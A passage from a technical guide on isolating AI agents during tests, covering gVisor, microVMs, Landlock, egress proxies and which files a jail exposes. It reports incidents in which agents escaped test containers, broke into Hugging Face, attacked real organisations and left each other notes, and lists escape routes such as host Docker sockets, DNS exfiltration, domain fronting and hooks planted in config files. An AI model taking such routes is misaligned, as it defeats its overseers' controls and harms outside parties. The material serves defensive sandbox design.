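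Docker provides more default restrictions than bubblewrap does, including a seccomp filter and reduced capabilities. But a container has network access and no memory limit by default, so the builder still has to configure both.

### System calls under gVisor

gVisor takes the place of runc. The tester keeps the same image and the same `docker` command and selects gVisor's program, `runsc`, as the runtime. `pytest` then runs under a process called the Sentry, which is a kernel written as an ordinary program.

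When `pytest` tries to open a file, gVisor intercepts the system call before the host's kernel carries it out. Its Sentry process looks up the path and checks the permission in its own tables, then returns a file descriptor that is valid only inside the jail. The Sentry uses a smaller set of host system calls for work it can't do alone, such as reading the file's contents from disk. A seccomp filter on the host restricts the Sentry too, so an attacker who exploited a flaw in it would still be in a confined process.

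METR's *Isolation Levels*, the documentation for its test system, warns that gVisor can look less secure than it is. Inside the jail, a process can create a user namespace, and its seccomp status reads 0, as if it had no filter. Both results reflect the Sentry's imitation of Linux, not the state of the host. A script written to check ordinary containers will therefore raise false alarms under gVisor. METR advises judging a breakout test by whether the agent reached the host.

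gVisor's extra step costs time in programs that make many system calls, as Podala Narasimha notes. The Sentry is also a reimplementation of Linux, so a tool that depends on some rare detail may fail. The tester should run the reference solution of each task under gVisor before giving the task to an agent.

### Booting a microVM

A program on the host called a monitor, such as Amazon's Firecracker, creates and runs a microVM. The monitor reserves memory for the guest, loads a kernel into that memory and provides a few virtual devices, such as a disk and perhaps a network card. It then starts the guest's virtual processor using KVM, Linux's interface to the processor's virtualisation features.

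The guest kernel boots, mounts the disk and starts its first program. The guest has its own process list, so the harness can't start a process there directly. Instead, a helper program in the guest waits for commands. In METR's microVMs on Amazon's Nitro system, this helper is a daemon called `execd`. It receives the request and starts `pytest`, whose system calls go to the guest kernel. The monitor has to make system calls to the host only when the guest kernel needs a device, for example to read a block from the disk.

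An attacker who takes over the guest kernel is still inside the virtual machine and needs another flaw, in the monitor or in KVM, to reach the host.

A product's name doesn't always show which type of isolation it uses. University of Cambridge's *Isolating agentic AI coding tools with Docker Sandboxes* explains that Docker Sandboxes, for example, are microVMs. Each has its own kernel and its own Docker daemon, so an agent can build and run containers without contacting the host's daemon. Kata Containers, an open-source project, runs ordinary container images in small virtual machines on Kubernetes, a system that distributes containers over many machines.

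A microVM needs access to the processor's virtualisation features, which a rented cloud machine may not offer. Some programs also fail in a microVM. In METR's Nitro microVMs, these include 32-bit programs and bubblewrap, which fails because the guest has no user namespaces. A builder who wants bubblewrap as a second layer inside a microVM should first check that the guest has them.

### How much of the host's kernel stays within reach

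Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, compared five sandbox products on one Linux server and recorded which system calls reached the host's kernel. Each product was built on a different engine and ran with its default settings. One workload ran `echo` 100 times, and the other made 100 runs of a Python script that loads two data analysis libraries. They also looked for a seccomp filter on each engine's processes and counted the system calls it allowed.

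| Engine | Type | Distinct calls, `echo` | Distinct calls, Python | Calls the filter allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Hypervisor | microVM | 5 | 8 | Filter on 32 of 33 threads, size unknown |
| Firecracker | microVM | 13 | 13 | 55 |
| libkrun | microVM | 22 | 25 | No filter |
| gVisor | Kernel in a separate program | 33 | 41 | 84 |
| runc | Container | 57 | 62 | No filter |

The counts probably understate the gap between containers and the rest. This Python job used 62 different calls in the container, but a hostile program could try every call the kernel has, and this product had no filter to block any. Under gVisor, even an attacker who controlled the Sentry would be limited to the 84 calls its filter allows.

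Isolation also depends on how each product sets up its engine. The libkrun product had no filter around its monitor, so an attacker who broke into the monitor would face one barrier fewer than with Firecracker. The runc row describes Daytona, a product that uses Docker, and a plain Docker container with the standard filter should do better. The number of calls is only a rough guide to risk, since one flawed call is enough for an attack. Andronchik and Lokhmakov decline to combine their measurements into an overall ranking.

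A simpler check is to run `uname -a` in the jail, which prints the kernel's version. It printed the host's version in Daytona's container, `4.19.0-gvisor` under gVisor, and the microVM's own kernel version in each microVM. A tester who pays for a microVM service but sees the host's version has reason to doubt that the jail runs in a microVM.

### Landlock and namespaces without a container

Some builders apply the kernel's restrictions directly with a small launcher instead of using bubblewrap or a container. Su and Wen did this for the shell tasks in their May 2026 paper. Their launcher uses `unshare`, a standard program, to start the command in new user and network namespaces. It connects the command's input to an empty source so that no program waits forever for typed input.

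The new process sets no_new_privs and checks which version of Landlock the kernel supports. It then loads rules that let it read files and run programs in a fixed list of system directories, and read and write files in the task's directory. It then changes to the task's directory and starts Bash with the agent's command. An outside watchdog kills the whole session after a time limit, which was 10 seconds in the experiments.

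The result has no network, can't write outside its directory, and needs neither Docker nor mounts. Its protection against overload is weak. Su and Wen use a text filter to reject commands that look like a recursive deletion or a fork bomb, a program that copies itself until the machine stalls. They describe no limit on memory or the number of processes. A fork bomb inside a Python script would get past the filter, so someone who copies this design should add a cgroup to set those limits. They also don't mention a process namespace, and without one a command may still be able to stop the user's other programs.

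Sandlock (Wang and Zheng, 2026) takes the idea further by combining Landlock with seccomp. It requires no root privileges, image, cgroup or namespace. Rules known in advance, such as which directories the command may read, go to the kernel before the command starts. When a decision depends on what the command does, such as which server it tries to contact, the kernel pauses the system call and notifies a supervisor process outside the jail.

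The supervisor copies the address, checks the copy and makes the connection itself. This prevents a known trick in which a second thread replaces the address between the check and the call. Sandlock can also collect a command's file changes separately, so the harness can accept or discard them.

Wang and Zheng ran ten checks of what the policy should allow or refuse, and all ten passed. `pytest`, `make` and Node.js ran unmodified. Sandlock needs Linux 6.12 or later and does not start on a kernel whose Landlock version is too old, which is the right behaviour for a jail.

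Like bubblewrap, Sandlock runs the command on the host's kernel, and Wang and Zheng put kernel vulnerabilities outside its scope. They also say cgroups remain stronger against programs that try to exhaust memory, because Sandlock counts only the address space a program requests. They recommend a microVM for hostile code on a machine shared by several customers.

### Start-up time, memory and files

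Wang and Zheng timed `/bin/echo` on a workstation with a six-core processor. It took about 6 milliseconds with Sandlock and about 44 times as long, roughly a quarter of a second, with Docker. They also list about 30 milliseconds for bubblewrap, 100 for Firecracker and 200 for gVisor, but describe no measurements for these figures. Wang works for the company that publishes Sandlock, so it is worth repeating the comparison on your own machine by running `true` a hundred times in each jail.

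A quarter of a second matters only if the harness starts jails often. If an agent issues 50 commands and each gets a new container, start-up takes about 13 seconds in total. If all 50 run in one container, the tester will hardly notice the quarter-second delay, because the model takes longer than that to write a single command. Start-up time is therefore a good reason to choose bubblewrap or Landlock when each command gets a new jail, but it matters little for a microVM that lasts for a whole test item.

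The first start can take much longer than later ones. METR reports that a large image can take a few minutes to start under Kata on a new machine while the system copies it to the virtual machine's disk. Podala Narasimha describes a Kubernetes extension that keeps a pool of sandboxes ready.

Logging can also slow programs down more than the isolation does. Under METR's stricter Kata settings, each program must be recorded before it can start. On half a processor, a shell loop started about 35 programs per second with this recording and about 410 without it. An agent that compiles a large project one file at a time could reach its time limit because of the recording alone.

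In daily use, virtual machines differ from containers most in how they use memory. A container takes memory as its programs need it and returns it afterwards, whereas a microVM runs its own guest kernel and usually gets a fixed amount. In METR's Nitro microVMs, a task that doesn't request resources normally gets 2 GiB of memory and half a processor, and can't exceed either even briefly. Under Kata, the host also counts its own cache for the virtual disk towards the memory limit, so heavy disk writes can make the host kill the virtual machine and the test item fail with an error. The tester should exclude such failures from the model's score.

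| | Bubblewrap | Docker container | gVisor | MicroVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What answers system calls | Host's kernel | Host's kernel | The Sentry, which makes fewer calls to the host | Guest kernel |
| Root or daemon | Neither, but needs user namespaces | Daemon, normally with root | Usually the same daemon | Access to KVM or a similar system, usually a managing service |
| Start-up | Short enough for every command | About a quarter of a second | Similar to Docker | From a fraction of a second to minutes with a large new image |
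| Extra memory | Almost none | Little, apart from the daemon | One Sentry per jail | A guest kernel and usually a fixed allotment per jail |
| Reproducible files | Only if the builder supplies a fixed directory tree | Image pinned by digest | The same images | Disk image, or container images through Kata |
| Left to the builder | All mounts, namespaces, filters and limits | Network, mounts, user and limits | The same as Docker, and checking that tools work | Network, shared directories, size and guest kernel updates |

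If the builder has bubblewrap mount the host's `/usr`, the next system update changes the test. The builder can easily avoid this by unpacking a container image into a directory once and having bubblewrap mount that directory read-only. Every run then uses the same programs and needs no daemon.

A task that needs a graphics processor (GPU) may not be able to use the stronger types of isolation. None of METR's gVisor or microVM options gives a task access to a GPU, so such a task runs in an ordinary container on the host's kernel. If it also runs untrusted code, METR suggests removing internet access, monitoring more closely, having a person approve actions, or using a dedicated machine.

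### Mistakes that cancel the isolation

In March 2026, UK AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* reported that leading models could often break out of containers that had common configuration mistakes, and that every successful breakout used a publicly known weakness. The builder can take four rules from these findings.

**Test containers should never run in privileged mode.** Docker's `--privileged` option gives a container all of root's capabilities and access to the host's devices, which removes most of the separation between the container and the host. People often add it just to get one program working. A task that needs these privileges should run in its own virtual machine.

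**Control sockets should stay outside the jail.** Anyone who can send requests to the host's Docker daemon can start a container with any part of the host's disk attached. A tester who wants the agent to use Docker should run a separate daemon inside a virtual machine, as Docker Sandboxes do.

**The runtime and the kernel both need to be kept patched.** Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that engine developers typically released fixes on the day they disclosed a flaw, but products built on the engines could lag by more than 471 days. In E2B, the default version of the Firecracker engine for self-hosted installations had not changed for 399 days. The builder should check the version of the engine inside a product as well as the version of the product itself. For bubblewrap and ordinary containers, the main thing to update is the host's kernel, and an update usually takes effect only after a restart.

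**High-risk tests are best run inside a virtual machine.** UK AISI ran every container in its breakout tests inside a hardened virtual machine, so a successful breakout didn't reach any real infrastructure.

It also helps if a system other than the harness enforces these rules. METR's cluster rejects privileged containers and host mounts even when a task's code bypasses the harness to request them. At METR's strict level, a test doesn't start if the required type of isolation is missing.

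### Choosing for a particular test

UK AISI's guidance for its sandboxing toolkit classifies isolation along three axes. *Tooling* covers which tools the model gets and whether it can execute code. *Host* covers preventing the model from escaping to the host or damaging it. *Network* covers which outside systems the model can contact. The axes are independent, so a virtual machine with an open internet connection is strong on the host axis but weak on the network axis.

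The toolkit has three plugins for Inspect. The easiest to start with uses Docker Compose, a tool for describing several containers in one file. The Kubernetes plugin runs larger environments and starts or stops containers as demand changes. Kubernetes doesn't provide a separate kernel by default, but the tester can choose gVisor or Kata for a container. The Proxmox plugin uses complete virtual machines and is meant for high-risk tests.

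The first case is a harmless coding task, in which the agent fixes a bug in a small project that the tester wrote. The agent needs a shell with no restrictions on its tools, but the network can be off. An ordinary container run through Docker Compose protects the host well enough, provided that the machine is up to date and the container mounts only the directories the task needs. Bubblewrap works just as well for a tester who has written their own harness and runs single commands. A microVM would add protection against a kernel attack, but nobody involved is likely to attempt one.

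If the agent works on repositories collected from the internet, it runs tests written by strangers and reads files that may contain planted instructions. It still needs a shell, and the network can still be off if the tester installs the dependencies beforehand. But protecting the host now requires gVisor or a microVM, because the tester can't rule out that some of the code targets the kernel. gVisor is easier to adopt for someone who already has container images, and Kata is the alternative if a build tool fails under gVisor. Each repository should get a fresh jail so that code from one can't affect the results of the next.

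In a test of offensive cyber skill, the agent has to break into something, so it needs attack tools and often root in its own machine. That leaves almost no restriction on the tooling axis, so the other two, host and network isolation, have to be stricter. The attacking machine and its targets belong in virtual machines, for example through the Proxmox plugin, on a network that connects them only to each other. Containers can still serve as targets inside those machines, but the tester shouldn't rely on them to protect the host. METR also recommends that in high-risk runs a person review the agent's tool calls live, with the power to end the run, because isolation limits which systems the agent can reach but doesn't control what it does on them.

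## Cutting off the network

Most tests should run with no network access, whichever type of isolation the builder chooses. A test that needs an outside service should have only one route out of the jail, through a program outside it that checks every connection.

### An empty network namespace

A new network namespace contains a loopback device and no route to any other network. A project's tests can still start a web server on `127.0.0.1`, the loopback address, and send requests to it, because both programs use the jail's loopback device. The host has a separate loopback device, so a jailed command that connects to port 5432 on `127.0.0.1` won't reach the tester's database on the host. If a command tries an outside address, the kernel returns the error "Network is unreachable". Looking up a name such as `pypi.org` also fails, usually with "Temporary failure in name resolution".

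Inside the jail, a process with root privileges over the network namespace can create devices and routes there, but something outside has to connect the namespace to another network.

Docker creates an isolated network namespace if the tester starts the container with `--network none` or writes `network_mode: none` in a Compose file. Bubblewrap creates one with `--unshare-net`. Its broader option, `--unshare-all`, also isolates the network unless the caller adds `--share-net`. Both tools turn on the loopback device. A launcher that calls `unshare --net` must turn it on itself, or tests that use a local server will fail. For a microVM, the builder leaves out the virtual network card.

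These commands print the network devices that a program sees in each case:

```
docker run --rm --network none python:3.12-bookworm cat /proc/net/dev
bwrap --ro-bind / / --unshare-net cat /proc/net/dev
```

Both lists should contain only `lo`, the loopback device. On some hosts they also show tunnel devices such as `tunl0`, which are off and aren't connected to anything. The second command mounts the whole host read-only to keep the example short, so it isn't a jail for an agent.

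Inspect's Docker jail is offline by default, but a tester can lose this setting without noticing. As UK AISI explains, Inspect writes `network_mode: none` into the Compose configuration it generates. If the tester supplies a Compose file, perhaps only to raise the memory limit, that file replaces the generated one completely. Docker Compose's default is a network with internet access, so the tester has to include `network_mode: none` in every Compose file they supply.

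### Why proxy settings are not a barrier

Environment variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY` can't force an agent's traffic through a proxy, which is a program that makes connections on behalf of other programs and can refuse unwanted sites. Many tools read the proxy's address from these variables, but a program can ignore them, and the agent can unset them.

According to Anthropic, `curl`, `npm` and Git over HTTPS follow these settings, but plain `ssh` and most database drivers ignore them. In a container with an ordinary network, `ssh` would bypass the proxy and connect directly. In an empty network namespace, the same `ssh` command fails because it has no route. The settings direct the programs that follow them to the proxy, and the namespace prevents any program from connecting another way.

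Codex's network access setting is easy to get wrong. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that turning it on gives commands unrestricted direct connections. The proxy that limits connections to a list of permitted domains is a separate feature and is off by default.

### What an empty network namespace leaves open

A network namespace separates network devices, addresses and ports. A command may still be able to communicate through other objects.

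A *Unix socket* connects two programs on the same machine, and many services create one as a file in the directory tree. If a mount brings that file into the jail, a command there can connect to the service, which runs outside the jail and can use the host's network. Mounting the directory read-only doesn't prevent this, because connecting to a socket doesn't change the file system.

The remedy is to give the jail its own empty `/run` and `/tmp`, where services usually put their sockets, and to mount no other directory that contains one. Running `find / -type s` in the jail lists the socket files still visible. A seccomp filter can also block Unix sockets altogether, though this may break programs that use them internally. Claude Code offers such a filter as an optional package. Codex's proxy allows only the Unix sockets the user lists.

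A jailed command can also reach the network through an inherited file descriptor, because an open connection stays in the namespace where it began. If the harness has a connection to an internal database open when it starts `bwrap`, the command could inherit that connection. Python's `subprocess` module prevents this by default by passing on only standard input, output and error, so the harness author should leave `close_fds` at its default and keep `pass_fds` empty. In other languages, the author may have to mark each descriptor to close when a new program starts. With Docker, the container runtime starts the command, so the command doesn't inherit the harness's descriptors.

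The jail's network settings also don't affect web search, page fetching or other tools that run in the harness or beside it. In Claude Code, for example, the list of domains for shell commands doesn't limit the WebFetch tool. The simplest fix is to leave such tools out of the agent's tool list.

If a test needs search, the tester can let the agent search a fixed collection of pages. Codex does something similar by default, searching an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. OpenAI says this reduces exposure to planted instructions, but that users should still treat the results as untrusted. An index of the public web may also contain published answers to the test.

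### Installing first and running offline

Most coding tasks need the network only to install dependencies, and the tester can do that before the agent starts. Codex cloud, the version of Codex that runs on OpenAI's machines, has network access during a setup phase so it can install the dependencies the user specified. The agent phase then runs offline unless the user enables internet access.

With Docker, the image build is the setup phase. It downloads and installs everything, and the tester then starts the finished image with `network_mode: none`.

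The setup phase needs its own protection. Packages can run code with network access during installation, so the tester should install them in a container that holds no secrets. Setup should also finish before the agent starts. If the agent could edit the list of dependencies and trigger a new setup, the packages it chose would run with network access.

Some tasks require the agent to install packages itself. The tester can then put a local copy of the packages in the jail. For Python, the first command below runs online beforehand, and the second works offline in the jail:

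```
pip download --only-binary=:all: -d packages -r requirements.txt
pip install --no-index --find-links packages -r requirements.txt
```

The option `--only-binary=:all:` restricts the download to prebuilt packages, so `pip` doesn't run any package's build code on the tester's machine. The download should match the jail's Python version and processor type, because many packages contain compiled files.

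Other data can pass through the harness. Inspect copies any files listed in a test item into the jail before the agent starts. The harness can collect results with `read_file()`, which accepts files of up to 100 MB by default. If the whole test machine is offline, the option `--sandbox-prebuilt` makes Inspect use images that are already on the disk. If an image is missing, Inspect stops with an error before any test item runs.

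The tester should run each task's reference solution in the finished offline jail, because a task that can't be solved there wastes a run and may lead the agent to try to break into other systems. In May 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run was asked to complete a spreadsheet using Google Drive files it couldn't reach. OpenAI's technical report on the later Hugging Face incident describes how the agent searched at length for another way and tried to break into an internal package service, one of the few tools available to it. It also helps to tell the agent that it has no network access and to let it report missing material.

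### Building a controlled exit

Some tests measure whether an agent can use current documentation or a live service. For these, the builder puts one proxy outside the jail and makes it the only destination the jail can reach. Network engineers call this an *egress proxy* because egress is traffic that leaves an enclosure.

One way to connect the jail to the proxy is to keep the empty network namespace and mount a single socket file that the proxy listens on. Inside the jail, a small relay program such as `socat` accepts connections on a loopback port and passes them to the socket. The socket file is useful here because it connects only to the service the builder chose.

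With Docker, an internal network is often easier. Containers on it can reach one another but have no route to the internet. The proxy's container joins both this network and an ordinary one:

```yaml
services:
  default:
    image: agent-image:1.0.0
    init: true
    command: tail -f /dev/null
    networks: [jail]
    environment:
      HTTPS_PROXY: http://proxy:3128
  proxy:
    image: egress-proxy:1.0.0
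    networks: [jail, outside]
networks:
  jail:
    internal: true
  outside: {}
```

The image names stand for images that the tester has built.

A Docker internal network isolates the agent less than an empty network namespace does. Docker normally gives the host an address on the internal network, so the agent may be able to reach host services that listen on all addresses. The host's firewall can block this access, and recent Docker versions have an `isolated` gateway mode that doesn't give the host an address.

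Older Docker versions also forwarded name lookups from internal networks to the outside (CVE-2024-29018). Docker fixed this flaw in 2024, and versions 26 and later are not affected. Inspect accepts Docker versions as old as 24.0.6, and UK AISI notes that Inspect doesn't check for security updates.

Suppose `pip` in the jail requests a page from `https://pypi.org`. The exit should work like this:

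1. `pip` asks the proxy for a connection to `pypi.org` on port 443, without looking up the name.
2. The proxy compares the name and port with its allowlist, a list of permitted destinations, and refuses anything that isn't on it.
3. The proxy looks up the name's network address.
4. It refuses the connection if the address belongs to the host, a private network or a cloud metadata service.
5. It connects to the address it has just checked and relays the encrypted data.
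6. It records the request and the decision in a log outside the jail.

The proxy does the lookup because a jailed process could use the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into addresses, to send data out. A lookup normally reaches a server controlled by the domain's owner, so the requested name can carry a message even if no connection follows. If the proxy resolves all outside names, the jail doesn't need access to an outside DNS server.

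The address check protects services that trust anything on the local network. A private address may belong to an office file server or a router. On many rented machines, a metadata service at `169.254.169.254` gives programs information about the machine and often temporary credentials for the cloud account. An allowed name could resolve to such an address, by mistake or on purpose. The builder should also block the corresponding IPv6 ranges.

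The proxy must connect to the address it checked, because a second lookup might return a different one. Codex blocks names that resolve to private addresses or fail to resolve. OpenAI says this reduces the risk of a changed answer, but that eliminating the risk would require using the checked address for the actual connection. OpenAI recommends additional controls at a lower layer if an attacker may control the DNS answers. A host firewall that blocks the proxy from reaching private addresses would be one such control.

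For each request, the log should record the time, the test run, the requested name and port, the address, whether the request was allowed, and how much data went in each direction. Refused requests are worth reviewing too, because they show what the agent tried to reach.

*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a similar arrangement for the company's own staff. OpenAI permits expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. It also logs the proxy's decisions. In an unattended test, the proxy should block unfamiliar domains.

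### Claude Code's proxy

On Linux, Claude Code runs each sandboxed command in a network namespace with no outside connection, and `socat` relays the command's traffic to a proxy on the host. The proxy's domain allowlist starts empty, and in normal interactive use Claude Code prompts the user about each new domain. Protocols the proxy doesn't support, such as the one `ping` uses, can't leave the sandbox.

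The proxy refuses to connect to an allowed name that resolves only to local addresses, which include the metadata address and the machine's own addresses. It does connect if the name resolves to a private office network such as `10.0.0.0/8`, which suits a developer who works with internal servers. A tester should prefer Codex's default, which blocks private addresses too.

Some defaults also need changing for unattended tests. In the mode that skips permission prompts, Claude Code permits domains outside the allowlist unless the tester turns on `strictAllowlist` or an administrator sets the equivalent. It can also retry a failed command outside the sandbox without asking, unless `allowUnsandboxedCommands` is `false`. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless `failIfUnavailable` is `true`. An allowlist entry without a port permits every port on that host, so `pypi.org:443`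 is better than `pypi.org`.

### An exit for one developer's machine

*Steerability via constraints* (Winninger, 2026) describes a design for a single laptop. The agent runs in a virtual machine, or in a container if it needs the graphics processor. In either case, its network traffic can leave only through a small proxy program called tinyproxy, which accepts only requests for encrypted connections on port 443 and refuses any domain name that doesn't match its allowlist. The list includes PyPI (Python's package index), GitHub, Hugging Face (which hosts AI models and data), and a few model providers.

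Firewall rules on the host restrict the agent's network access independently of the proxy settings. One set blocks the agent's user ID from reaching private and link-local addresses and those of the developer's private network. Another lets that user contact only the proxy. For the virtual machine, the firewall filters traffic at the machine's network interface. The agent can't remove these rules from inside its enclosure.

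The rules that Winninger describes apply to the agent's traffic, not to the connections that the proxy makes for it. Anyone who copies the design should therefore also block the proxy from reaching private addresses. Tinyproxy treats allowlist entries as regular expressions, so `pypi.org` also matches `pypi.org.example.net`. The entry should be `^pypi\.org$`. Winninger calls the system a prototype and recommends replacing its network and virtual machine parts with NVIDIA's OpenShell.

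*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi et al., 2026) adapts OpenShell for cases where an agent takes over its entire virtual machine. The program that checks connections runs in a second virtual machine, and the processor protects the two machines from each other and from the host. All the agent's network requests have to pass through the second machine. It opens a new HTTPS connection only after a record of the connection has reached an append-only log elsewhere, so the agent can't erase the record afterwards.

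The prototype runs on a development board that imitates the required Arm processor features, because no available commercial processor had them. Network throughput fell by half or more, but the team expects this to matter little for typical agent tasks. A proxy outside a normal microVM is much easier to build for an ordinary test.

### What a permitted hostname cannot guarantee

When the proxy permits `github.com`, it can check the domain name that the program requests but can't inspect the encrypted traffic. The agent could be reading documentation, downloading a published solution to the test or uploading the workspace. Anthropic warns that allowing broad domains such as this one can let data leave.

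The name a program gives the proxy may not identify the site that answers. Many sites share servers, so a program can name one site to the proxy and request another inside the encrypted connection. Anthropic mentions this technique, called domain fronting, as a limitation of Claude Code's proxy.

A proxy can check more if it decrypts the traffic. The builder installs the proxy's own certificate in the jail so that programs there accept the proxy as the other end of the encrypted connection. The proxy can then, for example, allow downloads from one repository but refuse uploads. OpenShell supports such rules. However, decryption makes the proxy more complicated and exposes everything in the traffic to it, including passwords, and some programs reject the certificate. Claude Code has an experimental option to decrypt traffic so that the proxy can insert secrets into approved requests. Anthropic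 says that this option doesn't add content filtering.

Even inspecting every request at a proxy doesn't reveal what a permitted service will do with it. Abdollahi and colleagues explicitly exclude misuse of authorised remote services from Airlock's guarantees.

### When an exit leads further than intended

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, UK AISI ran cyber challenges 122 times while the agents had open internet access. UK AISI reports that in 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving the research systems and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the institute's technical paper, which states that the attempts were unsuccessful and caused no known harm.

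*More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces a UK AISI statement that 17 of the 19 actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. An open connection that caused no trouble with one model may therefore be unsafe with another.

OpenAI adds that the agents had no explicit instructions on how they were allowed to use the internet, which UK AISI considers a possible contributing cause. Such instructions are worth adding, but an agent can disregard them. A proxy with an allowlist would at least have refused connections to systems outside the list.

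Filtering DNS alone doesn't reliably cut off the network. A DNS filter controls which names receive an answer, but it doesn't remove the route to the internet, so a program that already has an address can still connect to it. The filter is useful as an additional check on a jail whose only route leads to the proxy.

In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's test containers reached the internet through a service that the company had deliberately allowed. The containers were supposed to have no internet access, but they could install packages through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that Artifactory had internet access for downloading packages, and that agents found flaws that let them make it send other requests. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet, and the agent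 then got out through Artifactory. Over the following days, agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, looking for solutions to their test tasks.

Artifactory also connected jails that should have been separate. Many runs shared a login that let them store files there, and agents began leaving notes for one another, which required no security flaw. Most of the discussion concerned tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed came from this group.

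OpenAI had opportunities to stop the activity earlier. On 27 June, a monitoring alert led staff to the agents' messages in Artifactory, but the on-call team said the evaluation did not need to stop. After an outage in early July, OpenAI blocked the known weaknesses, removed the shared login from new runs and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, agents had internet access again through a different flaw. When OpenAI understood the extent of the incident on 20 July, it first blocked all outgoing traffic from the test containers and later removed Artifactory from that environment.

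The repairs in early July fixed particular flaws, but Artifactory could still reach the internet and the jails could still reach Artifactory. The builder should assume that an agent in the jail can reach anything the allowed services can reach. Before adding a service to the allowlist, the builder should find out which systems the service can contact, what an agent can store in it, who else can read the stored data, and which credentials the service holds.

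| Allowed service | What it may add to the jail's reach |
|---|---|
| Read-only package copy with no internet access | The packages in the copy |
| Package service that downloads on request | Anything the service can contact, and other jails if agents can write to it |
| Public code hosting site | Published answers, and a place to upload data |
| Model provider's service | Another AI model, possibly with its own web search |
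| Docker daemon on the host | The whole host |

A tester who only needs Python packages can avoid most of the risk by downloading them in advance. If the jail needs a package service, it should have its own instance that serves a fixed set of packages, accepts no uploads and has no route to the internet.

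## Choosing which files the command can see and change

A secret that a command can read can leave the jail even with the network cut off, because the harness sends each command's output to the model provider and usually stores it in a log too. If the agent runs `cat` on a private key, the key ends up in both places. A command can also write a file that takes effect only when a program on the host opens it. The builder therefore has to decide which files exist in the jail, which of them the command may change, and how the harness handles them after the run.

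### Building the file tree from nothing

Bubblewrap starts with an empty root directory in memory, and the options below add the files for a Python task. This example assumes that the builder has unpacked a container image into `/srv/jail/python312` and that the harness has put a fresh copy of the project into `/srv/runs/0417/workspace`.

```
--ro-bind /srv/jail/python312/usr /usr
--ro-bind /srv/jail/python312/etc /etc
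--symlink usr/bin /bin
--symlink usr/lib /lib
--symlink usr/lib64 /lib64
--dev /dev
--size 67108864 --tmpfs /dev/shm
--remount-ro /dev
--size 268435456 --tmpfs /tmp
--size 67108864 --tmpfs /home/agent
--bind /srv/runs/0417/workspace /workspace
--remount-ro /
--chdir /workspace
```

The programs and `/etc` come from the image and are read-only. The command can't see the host's `/etc`, which lists the host's users and often its internal servers. `--dev` creates a minimal `/dev` with devices such as `/dev/null` and `/dev/urandom`, but none of the host's disks.

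Each `--tmpfs` creates an empty directory in memory, and the `--size` before it sets a limit in bytes, here 256 MiB for `/tmp` and 64 MiB for the other two. Without a limit, Linux normally lets such a directory grow to half the machine's memory. `/home/agent` has to be writable because many programs keep caches and settings in the home directory and fail if they can't write there. The command can change files on the host's disk only in `/workspace`.

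The root directory is also in memory and has no size limit here, so `--remount-ro /` makes it read-only at the end. According to Arch Linux's *bwrap*, this option changes only the mount it names, so `/tmp` and `/workspace` remain writable. The order of the options matters. If the builder mounted a project at `/home/agent/project` and then created an empty `/home/agent`, the new directory would hide the project.

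With Docker, the image supplies the file tree. Setting `read_only: true` in the Compose file prevents changes to it, and entries under `tmpfs` add a temporary directory and an empty home directory. Inspect copies helper programs into the container for some of its tools, so the tester should check that those tools still work with a read-only root.

### Why adding is safer than hiding

The alternative is to mount the whole disk read-only and cover the parts that the agent shouldn't see. Every installed program then works immediately, which suits a coding assistant on a developer's own machine. But mistakes are harder to notice, because a directory that the builder forgets to hide stays visible to the agent without causing an error. When the builder starts from an empty tree instead, a command that needs a forgotten directory stops with "No such file or directory", probably in the first trial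 run.

A list of files to hide or protect also has to cover files that don't exist yet. *Claude Code Has Sandbox Escape via Persistent Configuration Injection in settings.json* (2026), an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, describes an example. Claude Code's sandbox left a project's `.claude` directory writable and protected individual settings files inside it. Before version 2.1.2, it didn't protect `settings.json` if the file was missing at startup. Malicious code in the sandbox could create the file and add a hook, a command that Claude Code would run with the user's full rights the next time it started.

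Claude Code now puts an empty read-only placeholder where a protected file is missing. If something kills the session before it removes the placeholders, they can prevent later sessions from saving their settings. The code editor Zed's bubblewrap sandbox protects existing `.git` directories, but it sets the list of protected paths only at startup, so an agent working in a directory that isn't a repository can create a `.git` there.

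A small project called deer hides files more carefully by listing the home directory each time it starts and blocking nearly every entry, so a new credentials directory needs no new rule. A builder who starts with an empty file tree doesn't need this step.

### What the real home directory holds

The builder should never mount the real home directory, even read-only, because reading it is enough to steal what it contains. On a developer's machine, it commonly holds the following:

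| Location | What a command could read | What a write could do later |
|---|---|---|
| `~/.ssh` | Private keys for other machines | Let someone else log in with an added key |
| `~/.aws`, `~/.kube`, `~/.config/gcloud` | Cloud credentials | Point the tester's next cloud command at another server or account |
| `~/.bash_history` | Passwords and server names typed into old commands | Little |
| Browser profile | Saved logins, and cookies that open accounts without a password | Change the browser's settings |
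| `~/.npmrc`, `~/.pypirc` | Tokens for publishing packages | Make later installations use another package server |
| `~/.claude`, `~/.codex` | Login tokens and past conversations | Add hooks that run outside the sandbox |
| `~/.bashrc`, `~/.zshrc` | Tokens that the tester set as variables | Run a command whenever a shell starts |
| `~/.gitconfig`, `~/.curlrc` | Names, addresses and sometimes passwords | Redirect data to another server |
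| `~/.local/bin` | The tester's own programs | Run a false `python` in place of the real one |

NVIDIA warns about the redirected data and the false programs in the last two rows. These changes take effect after the test, when the tester opens a terminal or fetches code. The tester then runs the agent's code outside the jail, so the agent doesn't need to break out.

If a task needs a file from the home directory, such as a Git config file with a name and email address, the harness can put a made-up version in the jail's home directory. If a task needs a real token, a service outside the jail can add the token to approved requests.

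### Limiting writes without limiting reads

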